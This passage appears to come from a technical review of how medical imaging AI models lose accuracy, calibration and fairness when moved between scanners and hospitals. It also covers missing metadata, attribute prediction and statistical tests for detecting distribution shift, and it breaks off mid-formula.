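In the prostate dataset, a network trained on Siemens scans had an AUC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans and 0.505 on scans from other manufacturers. The non-Siemens scans were also harder, since a network trained on scans from that group reached only 0.692 on them. A fairer comparison keeps the test scans fixed and changes the training data. Training on the other group lowered the AUC by 0.187 on the non-Siemens scans and by 0.134 on the Siemens scans. The same comparison for breast MRI gives losses of only 0.027 and 0.040, about as much as for lung CT (0.037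 and 0.043). The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset. A change of manufacturer can therefore reduce an MRI model to near chance, but the order of the three techniques could easily change with more datasets.

Splitting images by manufacturer also doesn't isolate the scanner's effect. The prostate scans came from three Dutch hospitals, and each manufacturer's machines may have scanned different kinds of patients. The cleanest test is to image the same specimen on two machines, as laboratories can do with tissue slides. This is seldom practical with patients, because a second CT scan or X-ray means a second dose of radiation.

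### What a move to another hospital costs

Equipment, patients and labels usually all change from one hospital to another, so a comparison between hospitals measures the combined effect of these shifts. A hospital about to buy a model needs to know that combined effect, but it does not show which correction would help.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that tested a CT or MRI model both where it was developed and elsewhere. Out of 342 records, only six studies met their criteria. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, and specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points. An earlier review they cite found that 81% of 86 algorithms performed worse on outside data, and that AUC fell by at least 0.10 for nearly a quarter of the algorithms.

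The two headline figures of the 2025 review rest on little evidence. Four of the six studies reported AUC in both settings, and it fell by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. Four reported specificity, which rose at the new site in two of them. The 24-point drop in specificity, from 94% to 70%, comes from one model that detects neck fractures on CT. The external test used older trauma patients, and the study compared just 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. The model's sensitivity was 85% in the first setting and 86% in the second. The review also contradicts itself in places; for example, its abstract includes X-rays but its methods exclude them.

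In one of the six studies, a model for multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI had an AUC of 0.836 at outside hospitals. A version trained on images with added artificial lesions reached 0.933, close to its 0.95 on home data.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, discussed in the previous section, reports a larger loss. Moffett and colleagues tested three networks, all trained on mammograms from Duke University, on 103 images from Emory University. The AUC for telling cancers from benign masses fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for the first network, from 0.88 to 0.69 for the second and from 0.88 to 0.80 for the third, a mean loss of 0.12. With so few images, the 95% confidence intervals for the two sites overlapped for every network, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

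The counts behind these figures show the same trouble with thresholds as in Scotland. For each network, the researchers fixed a threshold on the Duke images and applied it unchanged at Emory:

| Network | Specificity, Duke | Specificity, Emory | Sensitivity, Duke | Sensitivity, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 57% | 14% | 83% | 96% |
| ProtoPNet | 81% | 46% | 81% | 81% |
| VGG-16 | 83% | 43% | 81% | 96% |

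At Emory, all three networks classified most benign masses as malignant. Two of them also caught a larger share of the cancers, so their scores had risen for both benign and malignant masses. A new threshold could compensate for part of that rise but could not restore the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The same networks also classified the edge of each mass, for instance as smooth or spiky, and their AUC fell much further on this task, from between 0.92 and 0.95 at Duke to between 0.63 and 0.68 at Emory. Much of this drop may be annotation shift, a difference in how the images were labelled rather than in how well the networks read them. A biopsy determines whether a mass is cancer, but a radiologist judges its edge, and radiologists often disagree about edges. One radiologist labelled all the Duke images, while several labelled those from Emory.

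Another possible cause is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. If one hospital's patients in the training set are sicker than the others, a network can score well by recognising that hospital's images. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 article, describes chest X-ray models for pneumonia and for COVID-19 that had learned to recognise where an image came from. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, still lists scanner type, patient demographics and annotation style among the features that single-centre models exploit.

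Background shortcuts don't explain IAIA-BL's loss of accuracy on breast masses at Emory. Its developers had trained it to base its decision on the mass and ignore the surrounding tissue. Moffett and colleagues checked which parts of each Emory image it used and found that it still relied on the marked area around the mass.

### Three sites where performance held

A recent study of brain scans seems to point the other way. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish people with autism from people without it, using MRI recordings of brain activity from 871 participants at 17 sites. They first tested on each site in turn after training on the other 16. Their best single model, a support vector machine (a classical method, not a neural network), had an AUC of 0.679 over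 all sites. They then trained on 14 sites and tested on the remaining three, which were among the larger sites and had 359 participants in total. There, the same model had an AUC of 0.738.

Performance did not fall, but both tests used sites that the model had never seen, so comparing them can't show how much performance drops at an unseen site relative to a familiar one. The three sites also seem to have been easier than the rest. When the researchers left them out one at a time, the model scored 0.754, 0.716 and 0.797 on them, or about 0.75 on average when weighted by size, so 0.738 is no improvement. The result does suggest that the model performed about as well on these three sites when trained on 14 sites as when trained on 16.

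All 17 sites belong to one data release, and an AUC near 0.7 is too low for diagnosis. Ubaida and colleagues also cite an earlier blind competition on the same problem, in which the best entries reached about 0.80 on the organisers' private data and 0.72 on a site added after the competition closed.

Their study is more useful as a warning that part of a model's apparent loss of accuracy at a new hospital may come from an inflated figure at the old one. They began with an existing program with a reported accuracy of 99.9%, and found five ways in which information about the test cases had leaked into the model or its evaluation. The largest leak involved two sets of questionnaires in which the "diagnosis" was simply a total score above a cutoff, which the program could work out from the answers. With all five leaks closed, accuracy was 63.2%, averaged over the groups with and without autism.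 A hospital that bought the original program and measured 63% might have wrongly attributed the drop to its scanner.

### When a disease becomes rarer or more common

Disease prevalence can differ between sites even more than equipment does. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six public collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The share of images showing pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, ranges from 0.3% to 28.4% across the collections. One collection was built around pneumothorax, and some of the range must reflect how the collectors chose the images.

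If only prevalence changes, the AUC stays the same, as sensitivity and specificity did in the earlier pneumonia example. A fall in AUC like the one at Emory must therefore have another cause or be due to chance. Accuracy does change with prevalence, and reporting it alone can mislead. If the model from that example moves from a test set where half the patients are ill to a screening clinic where 1% are, its accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but the share of flagged patients who are ill falls from 89% to 7%.

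*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argued that researchers had concentrated on training methods and network designs and neglected changes in prevalence. A follow-up with 30 medical classification tasks, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that ignoring these changes can badly damage probability calibration, threshold choice and performance assessment. It also describes how to estimate the new prevalence from the data and adjust the model without new labels.

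The damage to the threshold is easy to underestimate. Suppose a clinic considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then flag every patient whose chance of disease is at least 10%. If the model's probabilities are calibrated for a prevalence of 10%, the threshold is simply 0.10. Now the model moves to a clinic where prevalence is 1%:

1. At the old clinic, the odds of disease before the scan were 1 to 9. A patient with an output of 0.10 has the same odds afterwards, so the image provided no evidence either way.
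2. At the new clinic, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99. To reach a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, the image must multiply the odds by 99/9 = 11.
3. The model still starts from the old odds, so for such an image it computes odds of 11 × 1/9 = 11/9, which is a probability of 11/20, or 0.55.

The right threshold has moved from 0.10 to 0.55. A clinic that kept using 0.10 would flag patients whose chance of disease is as low as 1%.

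The effect on prediction sets is milder, because only the mix of diagnoses changes, much as the mix of adults and infants did earlier. If the sets cover 95% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% lowers overall coverage from 92.5% to 87.5%.

### Calibration of predicted probabilities

Changes other than prevalence can also make a model's probabilities less accurate, often in ways that no formula can correct. The usual measure of this inaccuracy is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model's average confidence on a group of 200 X-rays is 90% and it classifies 150 of them correctly, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

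The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into probabilities. For example, raw outputs of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia give an 88% probability of pneumonia. With T = 2, the outputs become 1 and 0, and the probability drops to 73%. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases. Scaling doesn't change which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. But a T chosen using cases from the old scanner may not suit a new one.

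*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compares such corrections on 420 models and eight tasks, four of them medical: chest X-rays, retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results under shift by adding non-medical photographs of textures to the labelled cases used for the correction. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary cases worked well. The added photographs made probabilities on the shifted images more reliable for every dataset, whichever correction method they were combined with.

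This is probably because the strange photographs make the correction lower confidence on all images. Networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images, so lowering their confidence improves calibration there, but the same correction can make them underconfident on familiar ones. The experiments are consistent with this explanation. For chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on images like those in the training set. A hospital that expects its scanners to stay the same would therefore risk worse calibration on its usual images in exchange for protection it doesn't need.

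Averaging the outputs of three models also improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. However, the texture photographs often made these averages worse, and correcting each model on ordinary cases before averaging worked better.

Conformal prediction does not require calibrated probabilities, because its threshold accounts for any overconfidence in the calibration cases. It does not account for overconfidence that appears only on a new scanner.

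The same recent experiments also tested foundation models, which are large networks trained first on huge general collections of images and then adapted to a particular task. Under shift, these models were substantially better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and they also classified images better. A further correction still improved their probabilities significantly, so the general training had reduced miscalibration but not eliminated it. There is little published evidence on how much accuracy current foundation models lose between one hospital and the next.

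### Fairness at one hospital and the next

A network can keep its average performance at a new hospital while doing worse for some groups of patients. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using several methods meant to make networks fairer or more robust, and tested them on collections from elsewhere. They measured fairness by comparing how often groups of patients were affected by errors that delay treatment. For a network that detects a disease, they compared the share of ill patients it missed in two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. For some findings, the shares in these two age groups differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

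On the Boston data, several methods closed most of the gap between patient groups with little loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues then tested whether the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more, the relation was positive but weak. Rankings by overall accuracy were much more consistent, as the networks that ranked highest in Boston also tended to rank highest at other sites.

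A hospital therefore can't rely on a fairness check from another site, and the same caution applies to coverage within patient groups. Reducing gaps in error rates between groups may also widen gaps in calibration. Yang and colleagues found that the two were inversely related in networks that classify X-rays as normal or abnormal.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tests a leading foundation model for chest X-rays on five public datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than those of board-certified radiologists. The unfairness recurred across datasets, which is a different finding from a loss of accuracy between hospitals.

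### When patients and scanners are hard to tell apart

A network can treat groups differently only if it picks up something in the image that differs between them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

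Obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability to recognise race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still recognise race after the researchers removed bone-density information, and in most cases they did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

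Differences in equipment are another possible explanation. If Black and white patients tended to go to different hospitals, a network could predict race by recognising the scanner. Gichoya and colleagues therefore trained networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and these also predicted race well. The scanner's identity is thus unlikely to explain the whole signal, but settings that vary between patients on the same machine, such as the exposure or the patient's position, might still contribute. Staff choose these partly according to the patient's body and condition, so they can differ between groups unintentionally.

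Adding noise to the images reduced the AUC for predicting race to 0.74–0.80, and blurring them reduced it to 0.64–0.72. *Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 paper, reports in its title that altering the training images at random "improves fairness and decreases AI detection of race". A scanner that produces softer images could therefore change how much a network can infer about a patient's race. If the network uses that information for diagnosis, an acquisition shift could change its error rates more for one group than for another, even with the same patients.

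A change of patients can also look like a change of scanner. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers in patients under 65 and 20% in older patients, on either machine. Among cancer patients, 80% of those scanned on machine A are under 65, compared with 20% of those scanned on machine B. The model then misses 12% of cancers on A and 18% on B. A hospital that compares only the machines would conclude that B's images are worse, and might spend money on new calibration cases or an engineer's visit without helping its older patients.

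Comparing patients of the same age on both machines would reveal the mistake. This requires enough patients of each age on each machine, and a record of the patient's age and the machine for every image.

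## Missing records of scanner, site and patient, and what can stand in for them

Many archives omit the patient's age, the scanner or both. A hospital needs to know which scanner made each image to set a threshold for each scanner, and it can't compute coverage by age or race when those weren't recorded. Software can estimate some missing facts from the pixels or other records. Whether an estimate is good enough depends on why the fact is missing and what the hospital wants to claim.

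### Four ways a record fails

Information is often missing because nobody entered it. Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, extracted the headers of 151,090 examinations from one year at two departments of a German university hospital. The field for the body part was empty in 24% of the image series that came from a scanner. For paired body parts, the share of series with an empty field for left or right ranged from 46% for knees to 88% for hands. At a Croatian hospital, Napravnik, Hržić and colleagues (2024), in *Building RadiologyNET*, found the body part missing in 59.4% of cases.

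Fields that the machine fills in automatically may be more complete. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected header data from 498 British mammography machines. The sharpening setting was unknown for only four of the 135 machines made by GE.

De-identification removes recorded details that could reveal who a patient is. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, warns that it can remove metadata needed for later processing. For example, Joseph (2025), in *The Protocol Genome A Self-Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers*, shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the time between two scans of one patient, but it hides which patients' scans came before a software upgrade like the Scottish one. Access rules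 can have the same effect as deletion. In one widely used brain-imaging database, anyone can see participants' sex, but access to their race, ethnicity and age in years is restricted, according to *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging*. The hospital or database that supplied the images may still hold the missing facts, so a researcher can ask for them.

Wrong entries are harder to notice than empty ones. Iancu and colleagues explain that radiographers sometimes choose a protocol designed for another body part because it gives a better image of a particular patient, and the header then lists the wrong part. They cite an early study by Gueld and colleagues, in which some chest images were labelled as abdomen or head. *Deep Semi-Supervised Algorithm for Learning Cluster-Oriented Representations of Medical Images* reports that Gueld and colleagues had an error rate of 15.5% when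 they categorised a fairly small sample of images by their header fields. Such errors are unlikely to be random, since they depend on the patient's build.

A record can also be correct but too coarse. The British machines belonged to seven models, and each model had between two and seven software versions in use across the country. Even the version doesn't determine how an image will look. Mackenzie and colleagues show two Siemens machines of the same model and version that processed images differently, one of them apparently customised for a single clinic. Siemens machines also ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. The header often holds these details, but each manufacturer stores them in different fields, sometimes as strings of letters and numbers with no key.

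Version labels can be uncertain, as in the Scottish upgrade. De Vries and colleagues reported a change from version 1.7 to 1.8, whereas Mackenzie and colleagues attributed the jump in recalls to version 1.10.0.412. The notes for that version list a higher dose for small breasts and two optional changes to image processing, so two machines running it may produce different images.

Dataset names can be just as coarse. EyePACS and APTOS, two public collections of retinal photographs, each contain images from several types of camera (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*). Conversely, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues found pairs of skin-image datasets with different names but nearly identical content (2026, *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*). A developer who trains on one dataset in such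 a pair and tests on the other may mistakenly believe that the model has passed a test at a new site.

### What public datasets leave out

Researchers build and test many models on public datasets, so missing records in these datasets limit what they can learn about shifts. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) counts what the organisers of imaging competitions report about their data. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* does the same for eye images, and *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* does so for a large collection of cancer scans. A brain-imaging review covers 408 articles from the United States.

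| Share that report each fact | Scanner or camera | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition tasks | 57% | 30% | 5% in detail, 26% in part | – |
| Public eye-image datasets | 85% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% (ethnicity) |
| Human studies in the cancer archive | – | 45% | 44% | 32% |
| American brain MRI articles | – | 77% | – | 10% |

In the two rows that allow a comparison, the device is recorded far more often than the patients' characteristics. The counts do not distinguish information that was never collected from information that was removed before publication. They may also overstate how much is usable. Computing coverage for women, for example, requires knowing which images are theirs, but a dataset's description may give only the percentage of women.

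### Predicting an attribute

When metadata are missing, a hospital can check its other records before turning to the pixels. Iancu and colleagues suggest getting the body part from the radiology department's ordering system, though they have not checked whether it is more reliable. Napravnik and colleagues filled in many missing body parts by searching other header fields for words that indicate them.

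The British audit took information about scanner settings from images of a phantom, a test object that physicists X-ray at regular intervals. One department's 410 phantom images gave a history of the software on 26 machines from 2011 to 2024, without any patient data. If a patient's image still carries the machine's name and the true date, the hospital could look up the likely software version in such a history.

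When no other record exists, a classifier can predict the attribute from the image:

1. Collect images for which the attribute is on record.
2. Run them through a large network that turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding.
4. Measure its errors on images from sources that played no part in training.
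5. Apply it to the images that lack the record.

Gröger and colleagues did this for more than 1.1 million skin images from 29 public datasets. One attribute was Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from very fair to very dark skin. Prediction raised the share of images with a skin type label by 97.1 percentage points, so fewer than 3% had one before. They estimate that 5.8% of the images show the two darkest types, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide.

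The method assumes that the link between pixels and attribute is the same whether or not the attribute was recorded. Gröger and colleagues tested their classifier on two datasets held out of training, and it predicted attributes better than two leading foundation models. On 150 further cases, five dermatologists agreed with the classifier more than with one another. This result is encouraging, but it also means that experts often disagree about these attributes when they see only a photograph, so some of the "true" labels are doubtful too.

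The images that have records may also be unrepresentative. If most of them came from brightly lit clinics, for example, the classifier could mistake fair skin in a dim photograph for dark skin.

### Groups without names

Unlike attribute prediction, clustering doesn't need any images with the attribute on record. Yan and colleagues use it to create pseudo-domains, groups of images with a similar style that stand in for the unknown cameras or hospitals. They first train a network on the diagnosis for a few passes through the data, then take a vector that summarises each image from the network's first layer. The early layers mostly capture colour and overall appearance, while the last ones are more closely tied to the diagnosis. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, here four, so that each vector is close to its group's average. Finally, they train the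 diagnostic network with a small set of extra parameters for each group, and the network blends these sets when it processes a new image.

This assumes that style differences matter for the diagnosis and that the first layer separates them from disease. Yan and colleagues compared three versions of training on images from outside the training data:

| Task | No groups | Groups from existing labels | Pseudo-domains |
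|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, four outside datasets (AUC) | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Diabetic eye disease, each of four datasets in turn (accuracy) | 65.9% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue, a new hospital (accuracy) | 73.1% | 86.4% | 84.3% |

For the tissue images, the existing labels named the hospital and worked slightly better than clustering. For diabetic eye disease, the labels were only dataset names, which don't distinguish between the several cameras used, and clustering worked slightly better. This pattern makes sense, but differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The larger gains over training without groups come partly from the grouping and partly from the extra parameters.

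The clusters overlapped little with the diagnoses, as Yan and colleagues intended, but also fairly little with the labels for hospital, dataset or visible artefacts. In the skin images, two clusters corresponded to how the picture was taken (ink markings and dark corners) and two to the patient (dark skin and light skin). If coverage were low in one cluster, the hospital would still not know whether to recalibrate for a camera or for a group of patients.

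Clusters may also be highly sensitive to the training data, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, a study of health records rather than images. They instead build groups from the standard hierarchy of diseases, so that each group has a medical meaning. Nothing comparable exists for scanner settings missing from the image header.

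### Each image as its own domain

Hong and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation*, use no groups. They argue that images from one centre can differ as much as images from different centres, so a centre's name is a poor guide to how its images look. They support this with a two-dimensional map of the images, in which average distances within and between centres are similar. Such maps distort distances, but the variety of settings in the British audit supports the same point.

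Their network splits each image into a content code for the anatomy and a style code for the appearance. During training, it combines the content of one image with the style of another, or with a random style, and must still outline the anatomy correctly. Once trained, it uses only the content code. The method assumes that anatomy and appearance can be separated, and that the recombined styles resemble those of real scanners. The second assumption is riskier for a hospital, because training on styles that no scanner produces does not prepare the network for the next scanner the hospital buys.

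Hong and Liu trained the network on data from several centres and tested it on data from another. It achieved a Dice score of 84.4% on two structures in the eye and 87.0% on the prostate, better than several existing methods. The Dice score is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match.

Treating each image as a separate domain might produce a model whose scores vary less between scanners, but it can't provide a coverage guarantee for any group, because a single calibration case per domain is too few to set a usable threshold. Hu and colleagues object to the equivalent approach in health records, which treats each patient as a domain, because they consider it too fine-grained and unstable to train.

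### Learning from the fields that survive

A partly filled header still holds information about the image. Napravnik and colleagues discarded fields that were filled in less than 35% of the time and estimated missing values in the remaining fields from the other fields. They combined the header with the image and the written diagnosis to sort 1.3 million images into 50 clusters. Using all three sources gave clusters that matched body part and type of scan better than using any one alone. Clusters that separate CT scans from X-rays are useful for organising an archive, but this test doesn't show that they separate one CT scanner from another.

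Joseph keeps incomplete fields and fills each missing value with a special marker. One network processes the image and another processes the header, and training makes their outputs similar for the same scan. The system also learns to predict hidden fields from the image and the remaining fields. On three diagnostic tasks, Joseph reports AUC gains of 0.041 to 0.058 over the best alternative at outside sites. The paper has a single author and does not name the seven health systems that supplied the images, so the figures warrant caution.

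Both methods assume that the remaining fields mean the same thing everywhere. They can also fail if the missing entries carry information. Joseph notes that older patients' headers had more unknown entries. A network could use those entries to help infer age, then fail at a hospital that fills in its headers properly.

### Correcting a predicted share

Counting a classifier's labels gives a biased estimate of how common a group is, even if the classifier is good. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, A and B, and its archive has lost the scanner field. A classifier labels 90% of scanner-B images as B, but also 5% of scanner-A images. It calls 22% of all images B. If t is the true share of B, then

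0.22 = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t),

which gives t = (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20. In general, the true share is the observed share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate.

The correction works only if both error rates are the same in the archive as in the images used to measure them. This is the label-shift assumption, with the scanner in place of the diagnosis. If the false-positive rate in the archive is really 10%, the true share is 0.12/0.80, or 15%. A weak classifier also magnifies chance errors. With a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, the formula divides by 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes five points in the result.

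The same test applies to the estimate for dark skin. If the classifier recognised 80% of dark-skin images and wrongly labelled 2% of the others as dark skin, the observed 5.8% would mean a true share of 4.9%. If it wrongly labelled 5% of the others, the true share would be only 1.1%. If it missed half of the dark-skin images and never mislabelled the rest, the true share would be 11.6%. The exact share is uncertain, but under any of these error rates it is far below the worldwide 43.8%.

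### Ninety percent coverage in a predicted group

Correcting the share does not reveal which images the classifier got wrong, and coverage depends on that. Out of 1,000 images from the two scanners, the classifier sorts them as follows:

| | Called A | Called B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really from A | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Really from B | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| True diagnosis not in the set | 78 | 22 | 100 |

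Suppose the hospital sets a separate threshold for each predicted group and coverage is exactly 90% in both, as in the last row. These totals don't determine how the failures divide between the real scanners. In the worst case:

1. All 22 failures among the images called B are really from B.
2. All 20 scanner-B images that the classifier called A are among that group's 78 failures.
3. The sets then fail for 42 of the 200 scanner-B images, so coverage on scanner B is 158/200, or 79%.

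In the best case, every failure is on a scanner-A image and coverage on scanner B is 100%. If failures were unrelated to the real scanner within each predicted group, coverage on scanner B would be 90%, but the hospital would need evidence for this assumption. An image that the scanner classifier mislabels may be unusual, such as a badly exposed X-ray, and the diagnostic model may also do poorly on it.

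Grouping cases by predicted scanner still raises the minimum coverage on scanner B from 50% to 79%. The 50% minimum applies to any group that makes up a fifth of the cases. A better classifier, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, would raise the minimum to about 89%.

A hospital can therefore guarantee 90% coverage for images that the classifier labels as scanner B, provided that it fixed the classifier before calibrating and that new images in that group are exchangeable with the calibration cases. It can't guarantee 90% for images that actually come from scanner B, but it can state a lower limit on their coverage if it knows the classifier's error rates.

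A small sample with true records can narrow the range for coverage more than any number of predictions. If the hospital traced 200 scanner-B images with a known diagnosis and found coverage of 90%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%. Adding more predicted labels would leave the range at 79% to 100%.

### Should software infer a patient's race or sex?

Predicting a patient's race or sex from an image might harm their privacy, whereas predicting the scanner does not. A patient who declined to state their race could still end up with a racial label on file, which may be wrong and which an insurer or employer could misuse. A classifier that predicts race or sex would also work on other archives, including those whose owners removed these fields to protect patients. Restricting access to recorded race offers little protection if anyone can predict it from openly available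 images.

If a hospital doesn't record which group each patient belongs to, it can't find out whether the prediction sets fail one group far more often than the rest. Deleting the race field also doesn't remove the information, since networks can recognise race from the pixels. A diagnostic model may already be using it.

An audit needs groups, but it may not need to predict which group each patient belongs to. Researchers often have records of patients' sex and don't use them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that 366 studies of radiology products recorded the sex of the test patients, but only 59 (16%) reported performance by sex. Where records of race are missing, a hospital can ask a sample of patients to state their race for the audit. The audit can then measure coverage for each group directly, although patients who agree may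 differ from those who refuse.

If the hospital can only obtain patients' race by predicting it, it can compute the group totals internally and delete the individual labels. This limits misuse but does not correct the classifier's mistakes. The patients whose race it gets wrong may be those for whom the diagnostic model performs worst, and the audit would count them in the wrong group.

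## What a batch of unlabelled images can reveal about a shift

A hospital can learn that something has changed by comparing a batch of new images with a reference set, a sample that represents the data it used to validate the model. It doesn't have to work out which scanner or patient group each image came from. The new images don't need diagnoses either, which is useful because a biopsy result can take weeks.

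Such a comparison can detect a shift, identify its type or estimate how much harm it does. Detection works well with enough images. Identifying the type requires assumptions about what has stayed the same, and estimating the harm requires assumptions that are even harder to check.

### Comparing the model's outputs

The easiest test to run uses the probabilities that the model already produces. For each diagnosis, the hospital compares the model's probabilities on the reference images with those on the new images using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose 80% of 500 reference images have a pneumonia probability below 0.3, compared with 68% of 500 new images, and the gap is no larger at any other cutoff. The test statistic is then 0.12. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap above 0.086 in about 5% of such comparisons.

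A model with four diagnoses needs four tests, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each test may raise a false alarm only 1.25% of the time. This raises the required gap to about 0.10, and a gap of 0.12 still exceeds it.

### Comparing the images

Images can change without much effect on the model's outputs. A feature test therefore compares the images themselves, after a network called an encoder has turned each one into an embedding. Roschewitz and colleagues reduce each embedding to 32 numbers and compute the maximum mean discrepancy, which reflects how much more alike images are within the two groups than between them. The similarity of two embeddings z and z′ is

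k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between the two. With averages of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, it is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.16 = 0.06.

To judge whether 0.06 is large, the software pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the discrepancy, repeating this many times. If 9 of 999 random splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. This calculation assumes that the old and new images are exchangeable, so a small p-value is also evidence against the assumption behind the coverage guarantee. A large p-value doesn't confirm that assumption, because the test doesn't use the diagnoses. When splitting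 mammograms, Roschewitz and colleagues keep each examination together, because the four images of one woman resemble each other and separating them would cause false alarms.

Whether a shift is detected depends heavily on the encoder. A network trained to diagnose pneumonia tends to discard information irrelevant to the diagnosis, including signs of the patient's sex. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images, retain more of it. When Roschewitz and colleagues cut the share of women in a set of chest X-rays from 44% to 25%, encoders trained with labels missed the change even in large batches. Self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the sex shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images of the same type.

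Each test catches shifts that the other misses. Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates for batches of 1,000 images from a Spanish chest X-ray collection:

| What changed | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Share of images from each scanner | 75% | 100% |

A 5% detection rate is no better than chance, because the test raises an alarm for about 5% of batches even when nothing has changed. The contrast between the two tests was sharper on EMBED, an American mammography dataset with six scanners. With 250 examinations, the output test detected 25% of acquisition shifts, while the feature test detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. Using both tests together gave the best average detection rate.

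*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* adds a third method, which trains a network to distinguish old images from new ones. If the network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two groups differ. In simulations with 130,486 retinal images, Koch and colleagues found this method the best overall. It was the only one to detect a shift to all-female patients, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. It also requires training a new network for every batch, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider impractical for continuous monitoring.

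Koch and colleagues found feature tests less impressive than Roschewitz and colleagues did. In their retinal study, the feature test was worse than the output test at detecting a drop in image quality. They trained a network for each comparison, which they suspect is hard to do well, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues used encoders that were already trained. A hospital therefore can't assume that a feature test is sensitive until it has tried the test on shifts created from its own archive.

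### From detection to a name

Because the two tests respond to different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combine them to work out what kind of shift has occurred:

1. Run both tests, corrected for the total number of comparisons. If neither finds a difference, report no shift.
2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common each diagnosis is in the new batch.
3. Resample the labelled reference set to match. If the estimate for pneumonia is 20%, a fifth of the resampled images should show pneumonia.
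4. Repeat the feature test against the resampled set. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, the images have changed in some other way, which the authors call covariate shift. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before resampling and now match, report a mixed shift, meaning that prevalence has changed too. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

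The second step assumes that each diagnosis looks the same as before. Let wⱼ be the new prevalence of diagnosis j divided by its old prevalence, and p(j∣x) the model's calibrated probability of j for image x. If only prevalence has changed, the average over the new images of

p(i∣x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j∣x)

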